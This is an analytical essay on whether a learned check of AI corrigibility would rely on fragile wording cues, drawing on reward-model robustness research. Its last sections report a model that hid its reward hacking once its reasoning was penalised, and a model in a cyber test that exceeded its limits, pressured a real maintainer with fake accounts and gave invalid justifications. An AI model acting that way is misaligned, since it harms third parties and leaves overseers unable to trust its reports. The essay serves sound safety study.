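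A check could be accurate and still fail. Suppose, for example, that an overseer reads written plans, half of them corrigible, and misjudges 5% of each kind. Correct judgements of corrigibility would then match the overseer's approval 95% of the time.

Suppose also that the plans differ in 400 cues of wording, such as sentence length. Each cue follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 in approved plans and −0.1 in rejected ones. Within each group, the cues are independent of each other and of whether the plan is corrigible.

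A single cue matches approval only 54% of the time. But averaging 400 of them divides the noise by 20, to a standard deviation of 0.05, so the average for a typical plan lies two standard deviations from zero. Its sign matches approval 97.7% of the time, more often than corrigibility itself does, because the cues also predict the overseer's mistakes. A plan that the overseer wrongly approves still resembles other approved plans in its wording.

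The most accurate predictor uses both kinds of evidence. By the rules of probability, it should compute

$$s = 80\,\bar{x} + 2.94\,c$$

and predict approval if s is positive. Here x̄ is the average of the cues, and c is +1 for a corrigible plan and −1 for any other. The number 80 is 2 × 0.1 × 400, and 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 95/5. In a typical plan, the wording therefore contributes 8 points and corrigibility about 3.

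Suppose someone rewords the plans that aren't corrigible, raising every cue by 0.2 standard deviations. If one cue is sentence length, with a standard deviation of five words, the average sentence becomes one word longer.

| What the check uses | Matches approval on ordinary plans | Non-corrigible plans accepted as written | Accepted after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 95% | 0% | 0% |
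| Wording | 97.7% | 7.0% | 97.8% |
| The best combination | 99.2% | 4.8% | 90.2% |

A developer who compared these checks on ordinary plans would choose the third. One of its inputs is a perfect measure of corrigibility, but after the rewording it accepts nine in ten of the plans it should stop.

The two gaps contribute very differently before and after the rewording. Of the 4.8% of plans accepted as written, 4.5 points are plans that the overseer also approves by mistake, and only 0.3 points are plans that the overseer rejects. After the rewording, about 85 of the 90 points are plans that the overseer would still reject if the new wording doesn't sway them, and showing them the reworded plans would then correct the check. But if the cues predict approval because wording does sway the overseer, the overseer would approve many of those plans too, and showing them the reworded plans would confirm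 the error.

The example shows only that the argument is coherent. Real systems may differ, because real cues overlap. Many of them together may therefore carry less information than 400 independent ones, and it may be impossible to shift them all at once. Experiments on *reward models*, which predict how much people would approve of an output, are needed to determine how closely models trained on human approval resemble the example.

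### Is corrigibility clear, and does training see only approval?

Cats are an easier category than corrigible plans. Christiano gave only about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems. The forum glossary entry *Corrigibility* defines a corrigible agent partly by what people "would intuitively see" as attempts to correct it. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* (2026) reports that the researchers who introduced the term believed that even specifying the property would take more theoretical progress.

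Some cases are hard. A reader of Christiano's essay asked about an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. It can't let either party correct it, because that party could then cancel the treaty. Christiano suggested that the AI might answer to a court, which raises the question of how to set up the court.

The argument can still hold if corrigibility is a vague concept, because it needs only clear cases, such as a plan to disable the off switch. If corrigibility is less clear than that, overseers will make more mistakes and the gap between corrigibility and what they approve will be wider, so the argument's conclusion will be less surprising but no less likely.

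The claim that training contains only approval is more doubtful. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic intends its model Claude to have, and states that the document plays a crucial role in training. Carlsmith (2025) points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing. They therefore have to grasp early what people mean by honesty, which makes such concepts more likely to shape their motives.

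So the premise is false if it means that approval is a system's only source of information about corrigibility. A weaker version is still plausible, because whatever standard the developers write, a person or model has to judge whether an output meets it, and that judgement can go wrong in the same ways as approval. A system can also know the concept without relying on it. In the invented example, the best predictor had direct access to corrigibility and still gave wording more weight.

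### What counts as a small change to a plan

Arbital's *Act based agents*, another piece by Christiano, gives a simple reason to doubt that fragile cues matter. Anyone with "only the vaguest understanding of humans" can guess that the user would not approve of being killed, so a system would have to misunderstand people badly to choose such an action.

That is good evidence that the right answer is easy to predict when a plan is described plainly. It doesn't show that a learned function gives the right answer for every description of the same plan, just as the ease of recognising cats doesn't make image classifiers robust. But the premise about fragile cues needs a definition of a small change. For images, this can be a limit on how much pixel values change, but plans have no equivalent.

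A pixel limit is useful only because it roughly guarantees that people still see the same thing, so a definition of a small change to a plan should aim at that guarantee directly. One could call a change small if it makes no difference to what the overseer knows about the system or to the overseer's power to correct or stop it. Adding polite phrasing, using synonyms and reordering unrelated steps would then be small changes, but turning off a log would be a large one, even if it took a single character of code. Counting changed words doesn't work, because deleting "not" from "do not disable the log" reverses the instruction, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the plan.

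The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues carry over, because they need only a set Δ(x) of allowed changes and not a norm. Let x be a plan, let y be +1 if the overseer approves of the original and −1 otherwise, and let Δ(x) contain every version of the plan that differs from x only by small changes. A cue f that predicts approval on ordinary plans is non-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{x'\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x')\right]<0$$

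The condition is that harmless rewording can make the cue point to the wrong verdict on average. The 400 cues meet it if the rewording doesn't change what the plan does.

However, no program can tell which plans belong to Δ(x). A computer can easily check whether any pixel has changed by more than 8 levels, but checking whether two plans leave the overseer with the same knowledge and power requires the judgement that the classifier is supposed to learn. Developers could list rewrites that are almost certainly harmless, but training on that list would protect the system only against those rewrites.

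A corrigibility classifier also has to respond to some tiny edits while ignoring some extensive ones, whereas an image classifier can treat all changes within the pixel limit alike. A reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raised a similar worry about judging whether a business plan will be profitable. A tiny edit to the plan can slightly alter what people do, which can completely change the outcome, so the boundary between good and bad plans may be endlessly intricate. The reply was that an intricate boundary still exists and may be learnable, and that the problem is with present tools. Corrigibility may be easier to judge than profitability in this respect, because a cautious check can reject the whole intricate region, as Christiano proposed, though this also rejects some harmless plans.

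### Whether training can remove the fragile cues

Training doesn't make a classifier use every pattern that predicts the label. Which patterns an image network uses depends on how it is trained, and if a model already has a concept of corrigibility, using that concept might be easier to learn than adding up hundreds of faint cues. But ordinary training doesn't discourage fragile cues, and it rewards cues that predict the overseer's mistakes. Developers who want a robust check will probably have to train against such cues deliberately.

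This works perfectly in the invented example. Suppose a trainer rewords every plan in the least helpful way, by up to 0.2 per cue, and keeps the original verdict as the label. The best weight for the wording is then zero, as it was for Tsipras and colleagues' weak coordinates, so the check relies on corrigibility alone. Agreement with the overseer drops from 99.2% to 95%, but the check is better here because it no longer accepts plans that aren't corrigible.

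In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis argued in 2024 that something similar may be possible for real systems. His main evidence was that Gaziv and colleagues had found that changes made to fool robust networks also fool people. He also noted that a machine now seems less likely to learn human values with one crucial part missing, as people used to fear, because image generators don't leave the nostrils off faces. But he wrote that a function that judges ordinary actions correctly almost every time can still be unsafe if a system uses it to guide an enormous search through unnatural ones.

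A reader replied that adversarial training needs a model of what the attacker may do, as well as correct labels for the results. If the attacker is a superintelligent system trying to reshape the world, the developers may have to allow for any action. They can't assume that every situation close to a labelled one should get the same label, and people's labels may be unreliable, as they can be for altered pictures.

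In the invented example, the benefit of adversarial training depends on which attacks the trainer knows about. If the trainer knows about only 200 of the 400 cues, training removes those and leaves the rest. The best remaining predictor still accepts 66% of the non-corrigible plans after someone shifts the other 200 cues by 0.2 each. Adversarial training would improve the check but not make it safe, and tests that use only the known cues would not reveal the problem.

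Christiano suggested ways to give testers an advantage over whatever the system encounters in use. They could set the model's internal values directly instead of looking for an input that produces them, or use tools that show what the model is computing. They could also look for inputs that make the model do anything even slightly suspicious, which should be easier to find than inputs that lead to disaster. These ideas reduce the need for a complete list of attacks, but in 2018 they were still only proposals.

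Larger models may also come to rely on patterns more like those people use, without special training. Another reader pointed to a very large vision model that relied on shape rather than texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people, but agreed that such models still have adversarial examples.

### Refusing plans and searching for them

Image classifiers are useful despite adversarial examples, because most photographs do not come from an attacker. Carlsmith thinks corrigibility could work the same way. He argues that an AI's concepts can be somewhat alien as long as they lead it to refuse dangerous actions in the situations it actually encounters.

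He imagines two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training and testing. The second AI will behave differently in some strange cases, but that doesn't mean it will lie in the cases that matter. Two people can also disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched situations and both be trustworthy.

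Carlsmith also distinguishes between using a concept to reject actions and trying to maximise it. Recognising a cat in an unusual photograph requires a less exact concept than producing the most catlike image, because a search for the maximum favours images that the concept wrongly rates as catlike. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest one. Carlsmith hopes that an AI could rule out attempts to escape human control in the same way. Even an AI that did maximise "schmonesty", an imperfect version of honesty, might do something odd without trying to seize power.

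Many writers have argued that *values* are fragile, meaning that a powerful system pursuing slightly wrong ones would produce a nearly worthless future. Carlsmith has not seen a comparable argument for the fragility of corrigibility. Such an argument would have to show that a small difference in what an AI refuses to do, invisible in training and testing, probably leads to catastrophic attempts to gain power. The five premises support the claim that a learned check will accept some plans it shouldn't, but not that those plans are catastrophic or that a system will come across them.

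The obvious reason to expect a system to come across them is that it searches for effective plans. In the invented example, the best check accepts about five in every hundred non-corrigible plans as written. If a system considers a hundred such plans and then picks the most profitable plan that passes, it will pick a non-corrigible one if any of those five is more profitable than every corrigible plan. This can happen without anyone attacking the check or rewording a plan. Carlsmith discusses this problem under the name "nearest unblocked neighbor", meaning that when a rule blocks one route to a goal, the system finds a similar route that the rule misses. He regards it as one of the two biggest problems for corrigibility, along with giving the refusals enough weight against the system's goals without making the system too cautious to be useful.

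A search can also reach plans unlike any in the training data. A reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compared this to a video game in which random button presses have less than a 1 in 10^100 chance of beating the first boss. Almost certainly, none of a million random games would get past the boss, so a model trained on them would learn nothing about the later stages. Plans that achieve very difficult goals may be just as rare among the plans an overseer has judged.

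Christiano's answer was to keep training on whatever the system produces. This should work for mistakes that people can detect and undo, and it is probably how developers would handle most of them. It can't work for a mistake that disables the correction process the first time it happens, and Christiano accepted that this was the harder problem. Carlsmith would reduce that risk by limiting what a system can do and testing it thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it any dangerous options.

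A reader's comment on *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* objects that refusals of this kind may be only an outer layer. With current methods, the reader expects an AI's main planning to aim at outcomes, and a sufficiently clever planner would get around the refusals. Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky's whom Wilbin interviewed, would avoid this conflict by making corrigibility the system's only goal, leaving no other goal for the refusals to hold back. But the system would then be searching for whatever scores highest under its learned concept of corrigibility, which by Carlsmith's reasoning requires a more exact concept than refusal does.

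Carlsmith's comparison with image classifiers also has limits, several of which he points out. An AI that could cause a catastrophe must be far more reliable than a program that sorts photographs. An AI might also behave well during tests to mislead the people running them, which an image classifier has no motive to do. He is fairly hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives to restrain systems smarter than people.

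## Evidence from models trained to predict human approval

The existing systems closest to the imagined check are *reward models*, which predict how much people would approve of a piece of text, usually a chatbot's answer. Companies train chatbots to score well with a reward model, so researchers have studied closely what raises the scores. A reward model rates the quality of an answer rather than the corrigibility of a plan, and people can probably judge most answers more easily than an AI system's plans. But it is trained on human approval, as the argument assumes the check would be, so it can show whether such training produces fragile cues and whether a search finds text that exploits them.

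### How a reward model learns

Developers start from a language model that can already follow instructions. They show people a prompt x with two answers, y₁ and y₂, and record which one they prefer. The reward model r gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer the first:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

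With scores of 1.5 and −0.5, the difference is 2 and the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where y_w is the answer that people preferred and y_l is the other one. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if people preferred the first answer and 2.13 if they preferred the second.

A reward model is therefore in effect a classifier of approval. It sorts every pair of answers into a winner and a loser, and its decision boundary lies where the two scores are equal. The loss contains no information about why people preferred an answer. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features and all the weights start at zero. The first training step then changes the weight of each feature f in proportion to

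$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y_w)-f(x,y_l)\big]$$

which is how much higher f is, on average, in the preferred answers. Correctness gains weight in this way, and so does length if people tended to prefer the longer answer. (In another common method, people give each answer a score and the reward model learns to predict it.)

Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. So developers routinely use reward models to search for the highest-scoring answers, which Carlsmith considered a harder test of a concept than using it to reject bad options.

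### Edits that should not matter

RewardBench is a standard test in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. The best models get at least 95% of the pairs right. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) edited these pairs in 28 ways that shouldn't change which answer is better. Some edits paraphrase the text, add typos, put spaces around punctuation or rename the variables in a program. Others replace letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, which is about the closest text equivalent of an invisible change to an image's pixels. The researchers usually edited both answers, because wrapping an answer in quotation marks might fairly lower its score but shouldn't affect the ranking if both are wrapped.

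Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, with 3 to 70 billion adjustable weights. Accuracy fell substantially for both small and large models, in many cases to below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 edits.

The clearest case comes from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, in which the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts without changing the mathematics, a model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. A drop that large means that the layout determined which solution scored higher in more than a fifth of the pairs.

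If the allowed changes are harmless edits, layout is a useful but non-robust feature of these pairs, because it predicts the better solution perfectly and a trivial edit reverses the prediction. It is also a spurious cue, since putting an answer in a box doesn't make it correct. The test doesn't show where the reward models' preference for boxed answers came from. Boxed answers may have been more common among the good solutions in their training data.

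Most of the other edits are harder to interpret. Adding ten quotation marks on either side of both answers doesn't reverse any predictive cue that anyone has identified. It may just produce text unlike the training data, where the scores are more or less arbitrary. With images, researchers separated these possibilities by training new networks on slightly altered, mislabelled pictures. None of the studies described here does the same with a reward model or a classifier of corrigibility, so they can't show whether the fragile patterns in approval data carry real information.

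The size of the drop is also hard to compare with the image results. Wu and colleagues applied the same edits to every model, whereas the definition of a non-robust feature concerns the worst edit for each answer. They expected edits tailored to a particular model to do more damage. On the other hand, some of their edits would make the task harder for people too, such as one that encodes the prompt by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet.

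### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to score an answer y and a paraphrase ỹ alike, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2\big]$$

Here s is the score that people gave the original answer, and α, usually 10, sets how much a difference between the two versions costs. This resembles adversarial training, except that the paraphrases come from a language model that isn't trying to fool anything. The table gives the share of pairs each reward model ranked correctly:

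| Type of question | Ordinary training, original text | Ordinary training, edited text | Paraphrase training, original text | Paraphrase training, edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Coding and arithmetic | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

As with images, the more robust model is less accurate on unaltered examples. But the training also helped against edits it did not include. On chat questions, the average drop from edits other than paraphrasing fell from 15.9 points to 8.3. In the invented example of the 400 wording cues, however, training against known cues had no effect on the unknown ones. These results suggest that real cues overlap enough that training against one kind of edit partly protects against others.

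The exception is the safety category, where the paraphrase-trained model did worse on both the original and the edited text. This category tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal when refusing is appropriate, and it is the closest of the categories to corrigibility. Wu and colleagues suggest the model did worse because their training data contained no examples specifically about safety. However, the data also contained no examples specifically about coding or arithmetic, and accuracy on edited text still rose in those areas.

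*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a later paper on robust training, uses the same test to compare three training methods on reward models built from several language models. It also describes large drops in accuracy after minor edits.

### Length, tone and agreement

Length is the usual example of a misleading cue in reward models. People more often prefer longer answers, as Wu and colleagues note, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Length is a spurious cue if the judges liked the extra detail and would have rejected padding, but if padding impresses them too, the model is reproducing the judges' own mistake.

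*Sycophancy*, the tendency of a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear, is more clearly a problem with the judges. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Making the reward model more robust would not help, because it has learned correctly what people approve of. The equivalent for corrigibility would be an overseer who approves of a plan because it flatters the overseer's own opinions.

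The evidence on tone is more limited. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers in styles such as biblical prose and satire. None of the rewritten answers fooled the reward model, but the researchers counted it as fooled only if it preferred a worse answer. The result therefore doesn't show that tone has no effect, because a reward model whose scores varied with the style of equally good answers would also have passed.

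### Searching for overrated answers

Training a chatbot for too long against a reward model can keep raising its scores while making its answers worse. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's scores, then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly. As the search continued, the large model's score for those answers rose and then fell.

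The large model's verdicts were correct by definition in this experiment, so the fall must come from errors in the model trained to predict them. But the search could produce completely different answers, so the result is not evidence of non-robust features in the strict sense.

Bukharin and colleagues looked for such answers deliberately. They trained a language model to write answers that a particular reward model would overrate, and four people compared the results with ordinary answers without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the share of attempts in which the reward model preferred the answer that people judged to be worse, based on about 50 comparisons for each figure:

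| Reward model | Synonym swaps | Ordinary chatbot training, continued too long | Answers written to be overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

Some of the overrated answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. Any attentive overseer would reject them on sight, so the reward model had again failed to predict approval, and the people judging weren't at fault. These answers are closer to the strange generated pictures on which even robust image classifiers disagreed with people than to a cat photograph with an invisible change.

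The low figures in the first column are compatible with the large effects that Wu and colleagues found, because an attempt with synonyms succeeded only if the people judged the reworded answer to be worse than the original. A swap that raised the score without changing the quality didn't count, although a non-robust feature would allow exactly that. The figures therefore don't show that reward models resist small changes of wording.

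The middle column is more reassuring. The chatbot in that test had trained for three times as long as it should have, and Bukharin and colleagues note that such a chatbot often still writes good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. An ordinary search for high scores doesn't necessarily end in nonsense, at least with the fairly small chatbot they used (8 billion weights) and 240 training steps. A more capable system that searched for longer might find much more high-scoring nonsense.

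Replacing the human judges with a language model can hide the problem. When Llama 405B did the judging, the success rate against the 70-billion-weight model was 24% instead of 83%. Part of the difference may come from a stricter rule that counted Llama's judgment only if it stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. But Bukharin and colleagues warn that language models may overrate these answers too. A developer who used one model to check another could then miss many failures that people would notice.

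The overrated answers written for the Skywork model transferred weakly to other reward models, and there was no transfer between the two Nemotron models. By the standard used for images, the overrated answers therefore look more like bugs of single models than patterns in the data. However, the search favoured answers on which two reward models disagreed, so it would tend to miss weaknesses that both shared.

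Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among a chatbot's ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the answers written to be overrated. A developer could therefore ask a person to check answers on which the models strongly disagree, though this would not catch an answer that every model overrates.

### Adversarial training for reward models

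Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the overrated answers to the training data, marked as worse than ordinary ones, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, their search no longer found overrated answers. Chatbots could then train for two to three times as many steps before their answers deteriorated. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole process, including training the chatbot, took about three times as much computing time as usual.

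This is a better tradeoff than adversarial training has achieved for images. One likely reason is that the overrated answers were so plainly bad that the reward model could learn to reject them without losing any cue that helps it judge ordinary answers. But the result shows only that one kind of search stopped finding overrated answers. Adding many more of these answers made the chatbots worse, probably because the answers were too similar.

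### A classifier for injuries

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) made the most direct early attempt at an almost perfectly reliable text classifier in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They chose a category that most people find fairly clear, whether a character in a story gets hurt. One language model continued short pieces of fiction by a sentence, and a second model, the classifier, blocked any continuation in which a character got hurt. The classifier was small, with 304 million weights, and learned from about 166,000 examples that people had labelled. Examples that the labellers were unsure about counted as injuries in training.

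They set the filter to be extremely cautious, rejecting any continuation that the classifier scored above about 0.2% for injury, so it also threw out about a quarter of the harmless ones. This had almost no downside, because the story generator could always produce another continuation, and people liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. Christiano, who proposed the project, had suggested a similarly wide margin around irreversible disasters. Such a margin is a small obstacle when there are many harmless alternatives, as in fiction, but it might be a much larger one if only a few plans achieve a difficult goal.

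Among 100,033 new examples, the classifier missed only two of the 2,447 that contained injuries. But people trying to fool it found a failure after 20 minutes on average, or 13 with the help of software. After Ziegler and colleagues added such failures to the training data in three rounds, finding a new one took 44 minutes, or 26 with the software.

The ordinary test did not show this improvement, because the final classifier also missed two injuries. With so few misses, the true miss rate for either classifier could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would have had no reason to prefer the classifier that was twice as hard to fool, and could not have known that both could still fail.

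The failures don't fit well into the categories used for images. The testers could rewrite a passage however they liked and weren't limited to small changes. Many of their successes were borderline cases, in which the text implied an injury without describing one. In one, a character remarks that an injured person's hand is "your only one", and a reader has to work out that the other is gone. A model that misses this has probably misunderstood the sentence rather than relied on a fragile cue. However, the researchers could also get the trained classifier to miss direct injuries, so unclear cases don't explain all the failures.

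In a later review, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler wrote that the work fell well short of its goal, a system that, as far as the team could tell, never described an injury. The 2022 team had also tried and failed to train a language model to find the classifier's mistakes automatically. Bukharin and colleagues did this for reward models three years later, which removes one practical obstacle to adversarial training on text.

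### Larger models and longer reasoning

More capable models may be harder to fool. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models suffered less from over-optimisation. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger classifier to do much better on injuries, but they thought the basic problem would remain, because even the best models of the time failed to grasp many things that people understand. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, however, larger reward models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

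Reasoning before answering seems to help more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) gave two of OpenAI's reasoning models more time to think while under attack. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any adversarial training, though there were important exceptions. A check that reasons about what a plan would do might therefore rely less on wording than a reward model that outputs a single score. However, the study tested how models carry out tasks, not how they predict approval. The reward models described above also all date from 2025 or earlier, and today's much more capable systems could be considerably more robust to harmless rewording.

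### Penalising what a model writes

Two findings from October 2026 concern a different weakness: a model's behaviour can stop matching the concepts it uses in words. The first comes from a small training run at Google. The process that graded a model's solutions could also see its written reasoning, and it penalised the model for *reward hacking*, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high grade without doing the task properly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the use of words associated with hacking fell by 61% during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

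If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it openly discussed fell only from 89 to 80. So the penalty changed how the model wrote about shortcuts much more than it reduced them. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model talked about hacking roughly as much throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

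Mentions of shortcuts had helped reveal when shortcuts were being taken, but training against those mentions made them a less useful sign. A developer who trained a system on approval could have the same problem if the overseer disapproved of plans that openly mention avoiding supervision. The system might learn to omit the mention, leaving the overseer less informed than before. The experiment compared a model's output before and after training. It did not test small perturbations, such as whether slightly changing a finished solution would change the grader's verdict.

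### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

The second finding began with an accident in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm.

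Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in versions where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. During the task, it frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the behaviour was most prominent in Mythos 5.

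The model could therefore apply the concept of harming real people correctly when asked directly, but often didn't act on it when it had a task to finish. This supports the point that a system can have a concept without relying on it. It also slightly supports using a separate check like the one Christiano described. The model sometimes answered a direct question about its plan correctly even when its planning had gone wrong, so a system that had to ask that question and obey the answer might have stopped. The check would work only if the answers stayed reliable once the system had a reason to look for plans that pass it.

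On a more innocent reading, the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation while it was acting. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, partly because a model that gives invalid justifications for its actions is harder to monitor. Neither reading involves a non-robust feature. The researchers compared the model's answer to a question with its conduct during a task, and these differ far more than two photographs of the same cat. To test for fragility in the strict sense, they would have needed to keep the question the same, make irrelevant changes to the description of the attack, and check whether the model stopped calling it harmful.
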